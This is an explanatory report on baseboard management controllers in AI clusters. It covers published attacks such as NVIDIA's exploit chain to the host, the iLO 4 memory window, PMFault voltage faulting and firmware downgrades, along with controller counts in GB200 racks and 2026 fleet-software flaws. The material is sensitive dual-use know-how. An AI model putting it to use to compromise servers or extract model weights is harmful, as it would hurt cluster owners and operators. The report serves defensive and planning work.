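# Baseboard management controllers as implant sites in AI clusters

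## What is a baseboard management controller?

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small, separate computer on a server's main circuit board. It lets administrators monitor and control the server over a network, whether or not the server is running. A large data centre holds thousands of machines, often with few staff on site, and on any given day some will have frozen, had a fan fail or become due for a new operating system. An engineer in another city can use the BMC to restart a machine, read its error messages and reinstall its operating system. Otherwise, somebody would have to go to the rack with a screen and a keyboard.

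A BMC's host is the server it manages, meaning the main processors, memory and operating system. Engineers call this out-of-band management, because the commands travel through a channel that bypasses the host's operating system. The management network connects the BMCs to the administrators' tools and is ideally separate from the network that carries the servers' work.

Nearly every enterprise server contains a BMC, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and the firmware, even when the system is shut down. "Trusted" here means that the rest of the machine carries out the BMC's commands without checking them.

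AI servers also have BMCs. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a machine for training and running large models, relies on one, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. During a training run, such a machine holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the state of the training. If several states or their institutions own a cluster as a consortium, each has reason to ask who else can log in to the BMCs.

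### A computer inside the computer

The most common BMC chips come from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. Its AST2600 has two Arm Cortex-A7 processor cores and a smaller Cortex-M3, and the newer AST2700 has four Cortex-A35 cores and two Cortex-M4s, according to the hardware review site ServeTheHome. The AST2600 has roughly the processing power of a cheap phone from the early 2010s, more than enough to run a web server, a login system and a video stream.

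The BMC also has its own flash chip, which keeps its contents without power. The chip stores the BMC's firmware, the software that the BMC runs when it starts. This firmware is usually a complete Linux system. HD Moore, a security researcher who heads the company runZero, collected firmware from 40 vendors. He reports in his slides, *Lights Out*, that images from 33 of them unpacked into a full Linux file system with ordinary tools. HPE's controllers are an exception because their firmware is one large program on INTEGRITY, a commercial real-time operating system.

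The BMC stores its user accounts on the same flash, so its passwords need not match those on the host. Deleting a departing employee's operating system account may therefore leave their BMC account active. Many products can instead check logins against a central company directory, but someone has to set that up.

A BMC differs from other parts of a server mainly in its power supply. The server's power supply unit delivers a small standby current to the BMC, its memory and its flash as soon as the mains cable is live.

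1. A technician plugs the server in. The BMC starts and begins to answer on the network, while the host is still dark.
2. Someone presses the power button, or sends the equivalent command to the BMC. The main processors run the host's own start-up firmware (the BIOS, or its modern successor UEFI), which then loads the operating system.
3. The host shuts down. The BMC carries on.

Only cutting the mains power stops the BMC, as Moore notes. It keeps running when the server restarts, because the industry specification for BMCs defines a "hard reset" of the system as one that leaves the BMC alone. A BMC may therefore run for a year without rebooting, even if its server reboots fifty times.

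Several wires connect the BMC to its host and allow remote control without any help from the host's software. Many ASPEED chips contain the server's basic graphics adapter, so they can send the screen image over the network. The BMC presents itself to the host as a keyboard, mouse or disk drive over an internal USB connection, and the host treats these as real devices. Other wires connect the BMC to temperature sensors, fans and power switches. On some models, the BMC can also read or write the host's main memory without involving the host's processors, which is called direct memory access (DMA).

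### What one login allows

An administrator who logs in to a typical BMC can do the following, by Moore's list:

- switch the host on or off, or force it to restart;
- see its screen and use its keyboard and mouse;
- read and type on its serial console, a plain text channel that works even when the graphics do not;
- attach a disk image from a remote computer and start the host from it;
- install new firmware.

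This firmware includes the host's and the BMC's own. NVIDIA says the BMC also gives access to the BIOS settings and collects readings of temperature, power draw and fan speed. The server maker Supermicro also lists secure erasure of the internal disks as a BMC function.

A remote reinstallation shows how these functions combine. The administrator attaches an installation image, which appears to the host as a USB drive, then sets the host to start from that drive and restarts it. The installer opens in a window on the administrator's screen. None of these steps requires the old operating system to work, which is why the BMC is useful when a machine has failed.

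Not every account has these powers. The older management protocol, IPMI, ranks accounts as Callback, User, Operator or Administrator, and only Administrators can normally manage accounts and update firmware. But when Moore compared the command tables in different products' firmware, nearly all of them let Operators control the host's power and choose its boot device. He cautions that these are the levels the firmware registers, and that what each device enforces must be measured separately. Still, a consortium that gave its partners Operator accounts as a harmless compromise would probably be letting them decide what software a server boots.

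### IPMI and Redfish

The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI) is the older standard protocol for communicating with a BMC. Intel, Hewlett-Packard, NEC and Dell published version 1.0 in September 1998. Version 1.5, in 2001, added messages over a local network, and version 2.0, in February 2004, added encryption, a stronger login procedure and remote access to the serial console. Intel (2015) is the last revision of the specification.

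IPMI consists of short requests and responses. A request specifies a group of functions (such as sensors), a command within that group and any data the command needs. The response contains the result and a code for success or failure. The messages are the same on every channel, apart from their wrapping. A BMC can also act without a request, following rules an operator has set. For example, when a sensor reports overheating, it can send an alert or restart or switch off the host. The BMC is also the gateway to smaller "satellite" controllers on other boards in the chassis.

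Software on the host can send IPMI messages to the BMC through a local connection instead of over a network, without the usual login. Moore found that in OpenBMC, an open-source firmware, the BMC treats any message on this channel as coming from an Administrator unless the operator turns on a filter. This design made sense when one company owned the machine and employed everyone who had full rights on it. When different parties run the host and the BMC, the design lets whoever runs the host reconfigure the BMC by default.

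In June 2020 the companies behind IPMI announced that they would not update it again. Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) advised manufacturers and data centres to consider a more modern, secure and scalable interface, and gave Redfish as an example. Redfish, which comes from the industry standards body DMTF, works like the programming interface of an ordinary website. Management software sends requests over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, to an address that stands for a part of the server, such as its power state or firmware, and receives structured text in return.

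The move from IPMI to Redfish has been slow. In a 2026 scan of the public internet, where no BMC should be visible, Moore found 40,634 machines that answered IPMI. Part of the login procedure that IPMI 2.0 specifies is unsafe, so no update can fix it without breaking the standard. A second version of Moore's *Lights Out* slides recommends turning IPMI off and using only Redfish. This advice is sound, but it only reduces the number of ways into a BMC and doesn't limit what an administrator account can do.

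### Two ways onto the network

Some BMCs have their own network port, which is cabled to a separate switch port where the operator can strictly limit who can connect. Network diagrams are usually drawn as if every BMC had this layout.

Other BMCs have no network socket of their own and share the host's port. They send their traffic over an internal link to the host's network card, which sorts incoming traffic by hardware address and virtual network. The server and the BMC therefore share one cable and one switch port. As Moore points out, the operator wrote the access rules for that switch port with the server in mind, without noticing that the BMC is behind them too.

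The same chip supports both layouts, but the board's designer decides which are available, years before anyone plans the data centre. A single command can switch a BMC between them. This requires an Administrator account on Dell, Lenovo and Cisco machines, but only an Operator account on Huawei machines. An inspector who traces the cables on delivery day therefore learns how the cluster is wired, but would need to read the setting on every BMC, more than once, to know which layout it is using. Both layouts usually also include a direct link inside the chassis between host and BMC. Its traffic doesn't pass through a switch, so it doesn't appear in any switch's records.

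### Who makes them

A BMC passes through several companies' hands, and the first stage, making the chip, is highly concentrated. ASPEED held 70 percent of the world market for BMC chips in November 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). No newer percentage seems reliable, but the trade newspaper DIGITIMES still described the company as dominating the sector in March 2026. Nuvoton, another Taiwanese firm, also makes BMC chips. In November 2026 it expected its BMC business to grow faster in 2027 than in 2026 because of demand from AI, with cloud companies and startups among its new customers (Liu, 2026, *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join*).

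The American company AMI sells MegaRAC, BMC firmware that many server makers adapt and ship under their own names. OpenBMC is an open-source alternative, and the two are converging, since the firmware that AMI (2024) announced for ASPEED's AST2700 builds on OpenBMC. Supermicro has long used firmware from the Taiwanese company ATEN, and Huawei has its own open-source line, openUBMC.

Buyers mostly see the last stage, the server maker's brand. HPE calls its controller iLO, Dell's is iDRAC, Lenovo's is XCC, Huawei's is iBMC, H3C's is HDM, and Supermicro's carries the company name. Some of this variety is superficial. Moore started six shipped firmware images from four vendors on a single emulated AST2600 board. A consortium that bought servers from three countries, hoping that no one supplier could compromise them all, might find the same chip and much of the same code in each.

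### Implants, roots of trust and attestation

An implant is hostile code or hardware hidden in a device to survive ordinary cleaning. A BMC suits this purpose because the usual remedies for a hacked server are aimed at the host. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk does not affect the flash chip where the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts. Few security products check that chip. Neal Ziring, technical director of the cybersecurity directorate at the US National Security Agency, called the firmware "highly privileged" in a statement from NSA (2023), and warned that attackers could use it to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools.

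Manufacturers have responded with two kinds of protection, roots of trust and attestation. A root of trust is a component, assumed to be uncompromised, that checks firmware before it runs or measures it by computing a short digital fingerprint. Supermicro lists a hardware root of trust for its X12 and X13 boards, and ASPEED (2026) has announced a range of products with Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust within a chip. In attestation, the device signs a report containing the fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded, and a remote party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The report can be trusted only if the measuring component is uncompromised and the signing key is secret.

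Without such protection, an operator has to rely on what the BMC reports about itself. The obvious way to clean a suspect BMC is to install new firmware, but on many models the BMC itself performs the installation and then reports the new version number. iLOBleed, an implant that researchers found on HPE controllers and described in 2021, simulated the upgrade and remained installed.

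## What can a compromised controller do to its own server?

An attacker who takes over a BMC does not automatically control its host, which has its own passwords, disks and defences. The attacker can reach the host in several ways, which differ in how deep they go, whether they need a restart and whether the host could detect them.

Moore searched the IPMI command tables of 19 vendors, covering 34 product generations, and found 1,498 entries that reach the host in some way. He sorted them into four tiers, presented here from shallowest to deepest.

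| Moore's tier | What the commands reach | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The host's console, keyboard, virtual disks and power | 460 |
| 3 | Information about the host's state, such as crash dumps | 381 |
| 2 | Boot order, firmware settings and BIOS passwords | 405 |
| 1 | Processor registers, main memory and the BIOS flash chip | 252 |

An entry shows that a product's firmware contains the command, not that Moore attacked a server with it. Most of the commands that give the deepest access to the server are manufacturers' own additions, so a buyer will learn little about them from the published IPMI specification.

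### The server's own remote controls

A compromised BMC can do whatever an administrator can do through it, including watching the host's screen. *iDRACKAR, integrated Dell Remote Access Controller’s Kind Approach to the RAM* (Iooss, 2019) describes a study of a Dell PowerEdge R730 server for ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. The server's BMC, an iDRAC 8, had a built-in program that saves a picture of the host's screen. The BMC captures the picture with its own hardware, so the host probably cannot tell that anyone is watching.

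Typing is almost as hard to detect, because the host's records look the same whether an attacker is using the virtual keyboard or an administrator is using the remote console. Other devices would be easier to spot. For example, the BMC on Iooss's server could also present the host with a virtual network card, but this was off by default, and turning it on made a new network interface appear in the host's operating system.

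The console usually shows a login prompt, though, so a keyboard is of little use without a password. NVIDIA's offensive security team got past the login prompt in a study first presented in August 2023, according to *Breaking BMC* (2023), the notice of the talk from the hacker conference DEF CON. The team examined one of NVIDIA's own machines, which ran AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Without access to the source code, it found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

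Some of the flaws NVIDIA found in AMI's BMC firmware exposed BMC passwords. For example, the firmware encrypted its user database but kept the keys next to it. Another flaw let an attacker without an account run code on the BMC during a login attempt. The firmware also lacked several standard protections against memory errors, which made such flaws much easier to exploit. NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which patched them and coordinated fixes with its customers.

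Once in control of the BMC, the team opened the remote console and changed the parameters of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. This gave them a command shell on the host without a user name or password. The host's disk was unencrypted, so they could also read its contents, including old firmware update files.

Changes to boot parameters take effect only when the host restarts, and booting from a remote disk image also requires a restart. A restart stops running programs and leaves a gap in monitoring data, so an operator has a good chance of noticing. But servers also restart for ordinary reasons, and a patient attacker could wait for the next maintenance window.

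Dell servers have a built-in feature that suits this patient approach. Each time the host starts, its firmware finds several virtual disks whose contents the BMC supplies. According to Moore, the host's processor then runs Dell's management software from these disks with high privileges, before any operating system loads. An attacker who controls the BMC controls what is on the disks. Every Dell server of this kind starts this way, so their presence would not look suspicious. The commands that manage the disks, including one that recreates them, are registered at the User level, the same level as reading a temperature sensor.

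### The host's boot firmware

Secure Boot is the standard defence against tampering with the start-up process. The host's firmware checks the signature on the boot software and blocks any software that fails the check. Secure Boot was off on the machine that NVIDIA's team attacked. Even if it had been on, the team judged, an attacker could have turned it off by opening the firmware's settings menu through the BMC, unless the owner had protected the menu with a password.

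The team also switched off Secure Boot without using the menu. The BMC could read and write the flash chip that holds the host's boot firmware and its settings, so the team changed the stored settings directly. NVIDIA says it "tested and confirmed" this. A firmware password protects the menu but probably would not stop a direct write to the chip. This is an inference, because NVIDIA mentions the password only as a limit on the menu route. Some BMCs can also reach the password itself. Moore found commands for firmware settings, passwords, boot order or boot flash in products from Cisco, Dell, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro.

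BMCs have this access because an administrator may need to repair the boot firmware of a server that no longer starts. In *Subverting your server through its BMC*, Périgaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018) took apart the update files for HPE's iLO 4 and found that the same file format can carry new firmware for the BMC, the host's BIOS, a programmable logic chip and the power supplies. The format includes a field for the oldest version that the BMC should accept, but this was zero for every type of update. An attacker could therefore install an old but genuine version whose flaws are already public.

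Changes to the boot firmware take effect at the next restart and, like changes to the BMC's own flash, survive a new operating system and new disks. The operating system can read whether Secure Boot was on when it started, so an operator who compares this value across a cluster could catch the change that NVIDIA's team made. NVIDIA describes changing only the firmware's settings, but write access to the chip would also let an attacker replace its code, unless a root of trust checks it at start-up. The attacker would then control the code that reports the Secure Boot value.

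### The host's memory

Direct memory access is the least conspicuous of the demonstrated routes. Périgaud and his colleagues found it in iLO 4 while reading the BMC's firmware, where they noticed log messages about Windows hardware error records. Windows keeps those records in the host's main memory, so the BMC needed some way to read that memory.

Tracing the code revealed a movable window into the host's memory. The BMC selects a 16 MB block of the host's memory, which then appears within the BMC's own memory. The BMC can read and change the host's data through this window, and by moving it, the BMC can reach the rest of the host's memory one block at a time.

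Périgaud and colleagues reproduced this in their own code, which they ran on the BMC through a flaw in its web server. They then inserted code into the host's running Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without restarting it. The BMC sent commands to the host and collected the output through a small area of memory it shared with the new kernel code. The researchers saw this as a way to cross between a company's management and production networks, which administrators keep separate.

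HPE fixed the web server flaw in 2017, but the window is a hardware feature, so an attacker who gets code onto the BMC through another flaw can still use it. *Defeating NotPetya from your iLO4* (Czarny, Gazet and colleagues) reports that iLO 5, the next generation, has the feature too.

That paper is the best-known demonstration of the memory route. NotPetya is malicious software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. It restarts the computer without wiping main memory, encrypts the index that records where each file is on the disk, and displays a ransom message. The encryption key therefore stays in memory. The researchers infected an up-to-date Windows 10 server and let the malware lock it. They read the 32-byte key through the BMC in under a third of a second, then altered the malware in memory so that pressing Enter started the decryption.

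The experiment showed that a BMC can take a secret from a machine that is locked and no longer running its operating system. It did not rescue a real victim, and files that NotPetya had encrypted earlier, while Windows was still running, stayed encrypted.

This route's low speed is more of an obstacle to copying memory in bulk than to stealing keys. *Using your BMC as a DMA device* describes how the security firm Synacktiv connected the iLO 4 window to PCILeech, a public tool for attacking computers through their memory, and read about 1 MB per second. At that rate, copying 1 TB would take more than 11 days. Inserting a module into a Linux kernel took only 2 minutes and 38 seconds, although the tool did not know in advance where the kernel was. Synacktiv's test passed all its data through the BMC's web server, which slowed it down, and the firm expected a purpose-built implant to be faster.

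In *Turning your BMC into a revolving door* (2018), the same three researchers explain that an attacker with access to the server's memory can steal data without restarting the server, and can also recover private keys or get past a Windows login. In earlier reports, security testers had warned that someone could steal unencrypted data by restarting a server from a remote disk image.

According to Moore, the host's operating system cannot see the BMC reading its memory, but any changes the BMC makes to that memory remain there. The researchers' code ran as an extra thread in the Linux kernel and briefly saved the output of each command to a temporary file. Software that inspects the kernel closely could find traces like these, but an attacker with write access to the same memory would be trying to hide them.

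It is less clear how many other BMCs have such a window. Moore lists Dell's iDRAC as having "the same reach", citing the 2019 presentation of Iooss's study, but Iooss was more cautious. He examined the virtual USB devices, a programmable logic chip and a hidden device on the PCI Express bus, the fast connection between a server's processors and its expansion cards, and none of them gave him access to the host's memory. The remaining candidate was a small microcontroller that manages part of that bus and receives its firmware from the BMC. In the slides for the talk, Iooss judged that an attacker could probably use it to reach the memory, but he had not shown this. He also expected much of his analysis not to apply to iDRAC 9, which has a different processor.

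### The processor and its power supply

Some firmware has a command that lets a user send raw messages over the slow connections that link the BMC to sensors and other parts of the board. Moore found such a command in products from 17 of the 19 vendors, and it can reach memory modules, power supplies and expansion cards. Other commands pass messages directly to the processor.

Six vendors ship a command that writes to the management registers of AMD processors. The firmware registers it at the User level, so an account with few rights could change the processor's power limit, its temperature control and the setting that slows its memory, all without a restart. An attacker could use the command to slow a server, and the host's users might notice only that it performs worse than its neighbours.

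*PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) showed that such connections can also be used to break the processor's security and physically damage the processor. The main test machine was a Supermicro X11SSL-CF board with an Intel Xeon processor. A separate chip, the voltage regulator, powers the processor and normally supplies the voltage the processor requests. On this board, the BMC could also send the regulator commands, which could override the processor's request.

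A processor that receives slightly too little voltage keeps running but makes occasional mistakes. Chen and Oswald first lowered the voltage until multiplications came out wrong. They then targeted an SGX enclave, a protected area in which Intel processors run code that even the operating system cannot read. The enclave was computing digital signatures with a secret RSA key. With this kind of signature calculation, an attacker can work out the key from a suitably faulty result.

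The researchers ran 253 tests in about nine hours. The processor produced a fault in 194 of them, and 66 of those faults, or 26 percent of all tests, revealed the key. The same attack from the host's operating system had failed because the processor stalled as soon as the voltage changed and could not change it back. The BMC avoids this problem because it runs on its own processor.

Excess voltage permanently destroyed the processor. The Xeon's specified maximum was 1.52 volts, and the researchers twice raised the supply to about 2.84 volts, for about a millisecond each time. They destroyed a second processor of the same model in the same way, then stopped for environmental and financial reasons.

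Neither attack needs a restart. Setting the voltage too low crashes the machine, so the voltage attack on SGX could show up as repeated unexplained crashes, which would give an operator a reason to investigate. SGX's attestation would not reveal the attack, because the signed report covers the processor and the enclave's code but not the BMC's firmware or whether the BMC can reach the voltage regulator. Intel had already responded to earlier voltage attacks by disabling a control inside the processor, but PMFault does not use that control.

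The effect of PMFault depends on the board. Chen and Oswald crashed two other Supermicro boards of the same generation by lowering the voltage. The attacks they tried failed on Supermicro's next generation, the X12, whose BMC accepts only signed firmware and blocks raw messages to the voltage regulator. Supermicro had designed these protections before it received the report. The researchers would still prefer a regulator with a voltage limit built into the hardware, because future flaws might give an attacker another way to reach the regulator.

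### What stands in the way

The main defence against the memory route is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which limits the parts of main memory a device can reach. The host's firmware and operating system turn it on and set its rules. Moore says it can block a BMC's direct memory access. He adds that on servers running several virtual machines, the BMC may still be able to reach a virtual machine's memory if the software managing them has opened that memory to devices.

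An IOMMU protects a host only if the host turns it on. An attacker who can change boot parameters, as NVIDIA's team did, could probably start the operating system without it. This is an inference from documented capabilities, since no published experiment described here combined that step with an attack through memory. The attacker would also have to restart the server, which would give up the main advantage of the memory route.

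Whether a BMC can start memory transfers by itself also depends on its chip. HPE's iLO 4 can do so as part of its normal work. On Supermicro boards with ASPEED chips, Moore says that an attacker would first have to run code on the BMC, undo a protection in the chip, give the BMC permission to start transfers, and then restart the host. He thinks getting that permission is even harder on the AST2600.

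Encryption offers partial protection. Disk encryption stops an attacker who only restarts the server from another disk image from reading the disk, unless that image can also get the key. Some processors can also encrypt main memory, so a device that reads it directly gets only scrambled data. This would have stopped the iLO 4 method of reading keys. PMFault, however, obtained a key from SGX by making the processor compute incorrectly, without reading any protected memory. GPUs have their own memory and protections, which none of these experiments tested.

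Finding these routes takes skilled work. The iLO 4 study took about five person-months, according to the slides *Backdooring your server through its BMC* (2018). The effort required is probably falling, since Moore made heavy use of language models in his 2026 audit.

Moore followed seven products through the steps of an attack, from first connection to control of the host. He concluded that attackers can often gain full control of the BMC's software by combining several flaws, that altering its firmware is harder, and that getting from the BMC to the host is harder still. An administrator can easily restart a server from a remote disk, but Moore's conclusion about the host probably concerns taking over the system already running on it. A restart gives the attacker a working machine but discards everything in memory, including the keys that had unlocked the disks.

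## How many management controllers does an AI cluster have, and who can reach them?

A large AI cluster has around a hundred thousand management controllers of several kinds, and software that can command them together. Researchers who attack BMCs usually work on one server in a laboratory. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 and its close successor, the GB300 NVL72, are good examples of the hardware in these clusters because their manuals are public. Each is a cabinet of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

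According to the *Hardware* chapter of NVIDIA's GB200 manual, a GB200 rack holds 18 compute trays, nine NVLink switch trays, eight power shelves and two Ethernet switches for the management network. Each compute tray is a thin server with two processors, four GPUs and its own operating system. The switch trays carry traffic between the GPUs.

### The controllers in one rack

Each compute tray has an ordinary BMC with its own network port. In HPE's version of the rack, the BMC is an ASPEED AST2600 running NVIDIA's build of OpenBMC.

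The HMC, NVIDIA's second management controller, sits on the GPU board and manages the GPUs and the processors beside them. It has no external network port, so administrators reach it through the tray's BMC.

The tray's BlueField-3 network card also has its own BMC. BlueField is what NVIDIA calls a data processing unit (DPU), a network card that is also a small computer. The version in the GB300 rack has 16 Arm cores and 32 GB of memory, according to the device listing in NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps*. Companies that rent out servers use the card to limit what the host can reach over the network. The BMC can restart the card and open its text console, and NVIDIA warns buyers to change the default password, which is the same on every card.

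The BlueField BMC has its own port but is not fully independent of the server's BMC. NVIDIA's *Upgrading BlueField Software Components Using PLDM* describes how the server's BMC can send new firmware to the card, including firmware for the card's BMC. If a consortium gave control of the two BMCs to different members, it would need to find out whether the member controlling the server's BMC could still replace the firmware on the card's BMC.

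Each NVLink switch tray also has a BMC, which can update its own firmware and the tray's boot firmware. NVIDIA notes that customers who leave the BMC's network port unconnected can still use its functions through the tray's main operating system. Updates to the NVLink switch chips must start from that operating system.

The power shelves convert the building's power to the direct current that the trays use. Each shelf has a management port and a controller with its own firmware. NVIDIA's update tool can reset a shelf remotely, so an attacker with access to enough shelves could probably shut down the whole rack.

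### The count

The number of controllers depends mainly on how many BlueField cards each tray has. NVIDIA's own DGX GB200 has two per tray, or 36 per rack (NVIDIA, *DGX GB200*). HPE's trays and the GB300 design in NVIDIA's *Appendix B* have one by default.

| Controller | One BlueField card per tray | Two cards per tray |
|---|---|---|
| Compute tray BMC | 18 | 18 |
| HMC | 18 | 18 |
| BlueField BMC | 18 | 36 |
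| NVLink switch tray BMC | 9 | 9 |
| Total per rack | 63 | 81 |

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs fills about 1,389 of these racks, so it has roughly 87,500 controllers if each tray has one card, or 112,500 if each has two. Including the power shelves raises the totals to about 98,600 and 123,600. Storage servers, management servers and network switches add more.

An inspector who counted cables would get the wrong inventory of controllers. The HMCs have no cables of their own, and NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* gives each compute tray three out-of-band connections. NVIDIA specifies 71 out-of-band cables for each GB300 rack, which equals 63 controllers plus eight power shelves only by coincidence.

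### One upload for processors and GPUs

Lenovo's *Update the compute tray firmware*, part of its GB300 manual, describes how an administrator can update a tray's firmware with a single login to its BMC. The administrator sends a firmware file to the BMC's network address, using the BMC's user name and password. If the file is an HMC package, the update also covers the firmware of the processors and GPUs. The administrator then cuts and restores the tray's power to start the new versions.

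The *Introduction* to NVIDIA's guide for its firmware update tool lists several parts that can be updated out of band but not from the host's operating system: the GPUs, the BMC, the programmable logic chips, and the roots of trust for the BMC and the processors. An administrator who runs the host but has no BMC login therefore cannot install a security fix for the GPU's firmware, and must wait for whoever runs the management network.

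According to Lenovo's manual, administrators still update network cards and disk drives from the host. On NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX B200, newer BMC versions can also update the drives and the TPM, a security chip that stores keys and records which software the host started. The set of parts that a BMC login can reach seems to be growing.

NVIDIA signs the update packages, so a stolen login should not be enough to install altered GPU firmware. It may still be enough to install an older, genuine version with known flaws, because NVIDIA's tool has a setting that forces an update.

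An update is also hard to hide in the middle of a training run. NVIDIA tells DGX B200 administrators to stop all GPU work first, because GPU activity can block the update. On the GB200 and GB300, the final power cycle also cuts standby power, so the BMC disappears from the network for several minutes.

NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, keeps this arrangement. The sample inventory in NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples* shows a BMC, an HMC and four GPUs in each compute tray, which implies 18 compute trays and 36 of these controllers per rack. An administrator can update a single GPU's firmware by sending the package to the BMC. Installing older firmware on the compute trays requires the force option, but the switch trays accept older versions by default.

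The number of BlueField controllers in a Vera Rubin rack is less clear, because the sample inventory doesn't list any BlueField cards. In the smaller Rubin NVL8 system, the newer BlueField-4 card has its own BMC on the out-of-band network, according to NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*.

### The network that joins them

NVIDIA's reference design for clusters of GB200 racks, the DGX SuperPOD, puts all the management ports on one out-of-band network. The network covers the compute and switch trays, storage, management servers, network equipment and the racks' power distribution units. The GB200 edition of NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* states that ordinary users have no need for direct access to these ports.

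The out-of-band network is physically separate only at the lower level. The management ports connect to their own small switches, but these feed into larger switches that also carry storage and ordinary administration traffic. There, the switches' settings keep it apart as a virtual network. The GB300 design also relies on virtual separation. A wrong setting or a compromised switch could therefore connect networks that the design is meant to keep separate.

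The SuperPOD design also announces the out-of-band network's routes to the customer's network. Equipment there can use these routes to send traffic to the out-of-band network, so the customer's firewall has to control access.

Administrators run the cluster from a server called the head node. NVIDIA's *Networking* lists one network that gives the head node access to the out-of-band interfaces of every component in the rack, and another that links it to the company network or, if the owner allows it, the internet. Someone who broke into the head node could therefore reach the BMCs without getting past the management network's defences.

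### Software that holds the logins

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 25,000 compute trays, too many for anyone to log in to each BMC by hand. Fleet management software logs in instead, so it has to hold the credentials.

In NVIDIA's own systems, Base Command Manager does this job. It runs the cluster from the head node and is part of a suite called Mission Control. NVIDIA's *GB200/GB300 Rack Firmware Update* tells administrators to enter the BMC login once for a whole category of trays, since all DGX trays of this type have the same default password. One command can then update the firmware of a range of trays or switch on every tray in the category.

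NVIDIA Infra Controller (NICo), also called NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller, is open-source software for companies that rent out whole servers. NVIDIA's *BMC and Out-of-Band Setup* describes how it takes over a new machine:

1. The operator supplies a list of expected machines, with their serial numbers and factory passwords.
2. The machine's BMC asks the network for an address, which tells NICo that the machine has arrived.
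3. NICo logs in with the factory password and replaces it with one that the operator has chosen for the site.

One credential then works on every host BMC at the site, and a second works on every BlueField BMC. With these credentials, NICo can switch machines on and off, change their boot order, turn Secure Boot on or off and install firmware. Those are most of the steps that NVIDIA's security team used to get from a BMC to its host.

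The operator can also store a separate password for each BMC, as NVIDIA's *Create Or Update BMC Credential* shows. This would limit the damage if one password leaked, but it would not help much if an attacker took over NICo, which needs access to every password. NVIDIA's *What is NICo?* says an operator can run the top layer of the software in a central cloud and connect several sites to it, so the people giving commands to a cluster's BMCs may not be in the same country as the cluster.

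### Flaws in fleet software in 2026

On 22 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in NICo, according to Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese trade press report. They affect versions up to 1.9 on Linux, and version 2.0 fixes them.

The most serious flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10, is a hard-coded credential, meaning a password or key built into the software. Anyone who extracts it from one copy can try it on other installations. Flaws rated that high can usually be exploited over a network without an account. Five more flaws are rated high. One left a function without any login check, and another let attackers run operating system commands. An attacker who used the credential might also have been able to use the stored BMC logins, but this is an inference, because Security NEXT does not describe what the credential opened.

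The fix was probably available three weeks before the warning, since NVIDIA's release notes for version 2.1 appear to date from 31 August. NICo is open source, so an attentive attacker could have compared the versions and found the flaw before many operators knew they had to update.

NVIDIA had a similar problem in UFM Enterprise, its software for managing the InfiniBand networks that link racks. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-24166* (2026), an entry from the Spanish government's cybersecurity centre, describes a hard-coded encryption key that an attacker could use to extract information. The flaw is rated only medium severity.

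OpenStack Ironic, a widely used open-source tool for installing and managing physical servers, had a flaw that was less severe in form but involved the BMC more directly. Ironic can send raw IPMI commands to a server's BMC, and it let only system administrators do so directly. But Ironic installs a server in a sequence of steps, and one of the available steps also sent raw commands. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026), published on 8 July, explains that any user allowed to install a server directly through Ironic could add this step and send any commands they chose to that server's BMC. Users who could start certain cleaning or servicing jobs could do the same.

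Raw commands include ones the manufacturers added themselves, so a customer who rented the server for a day might have made a change that was still there when the next customer started using it. Dmitry Tantsur of Red Hat and Tuomo Tanskanen of Ericsson found the flaw. The patches block raw commands in the affected types of job.

### The people with access

The operator's administrators have the broadest access. Anyone who controls the head node or the fleet software can, in effect, log in to every BMC. NICo lets only accounts with a provider administrator role change the site-wide BMC password, but the operator decides how many people hold that role.

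Vendors' technicians probably also need administrator logins for a time, because bringing up a rack involves setting up its BMCs and aligning their firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the company offers specialists to help plan, install and start up a SuperPOD, and its support contract covers the servers, storage, network and software. An owner would have to change the passwords once the technicians left.

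Integrators, which assemble complete racks, handle the controllers even earlier. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Solutions* advertises cabling, testing of whole racks and clusters, delivery and on-site service. The integrator has to switch a rack on to test it, presumably with the BMCs' factory passwords still in place, and the owner isn't normally there.

An owner may house its racks in a commercial data centre, where colocation staff can reach the hardware without a login. NVIDIA places the trays' network ports at the front of the rack, and the fleet software would not stop someone from moving a cable. The NVLink switches also have serial console ports, which a person can use without touching the management network, though a password may protect the console.

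Tenants, who rent machines in the cluster, have less access to the BMC but full control of the host. NICo gives them a live console through the BMC. A tenant with administrator rights on the host may also be able to send messages to the BMC over the internal connection that needs no login. In Lenovo's manual, administrators use such a connection for routine maintenance, cutting the tray's power by sending a manufacturer-specific IPMI command from the tray's own operating system.

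NVIDIA's *Overview* states that NICo's designers assume a rented machine is untrustworthy. The software locks down firmware settings and cleans machines between tenants. A consortium member with administrator rights on the hosts is in much the same position as a tenant.

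## How have these controllers been broken into?

Most known break-ins to BMCs have come over the network, through a guessed password or a flaw in the login. Researchers have also broken into BMCs from the host, and have found flaws that a malicious component on the board could use. A firewall does not stop an attacker who is already on the host or the board, which matters when different people run the hosts and the BMCs.

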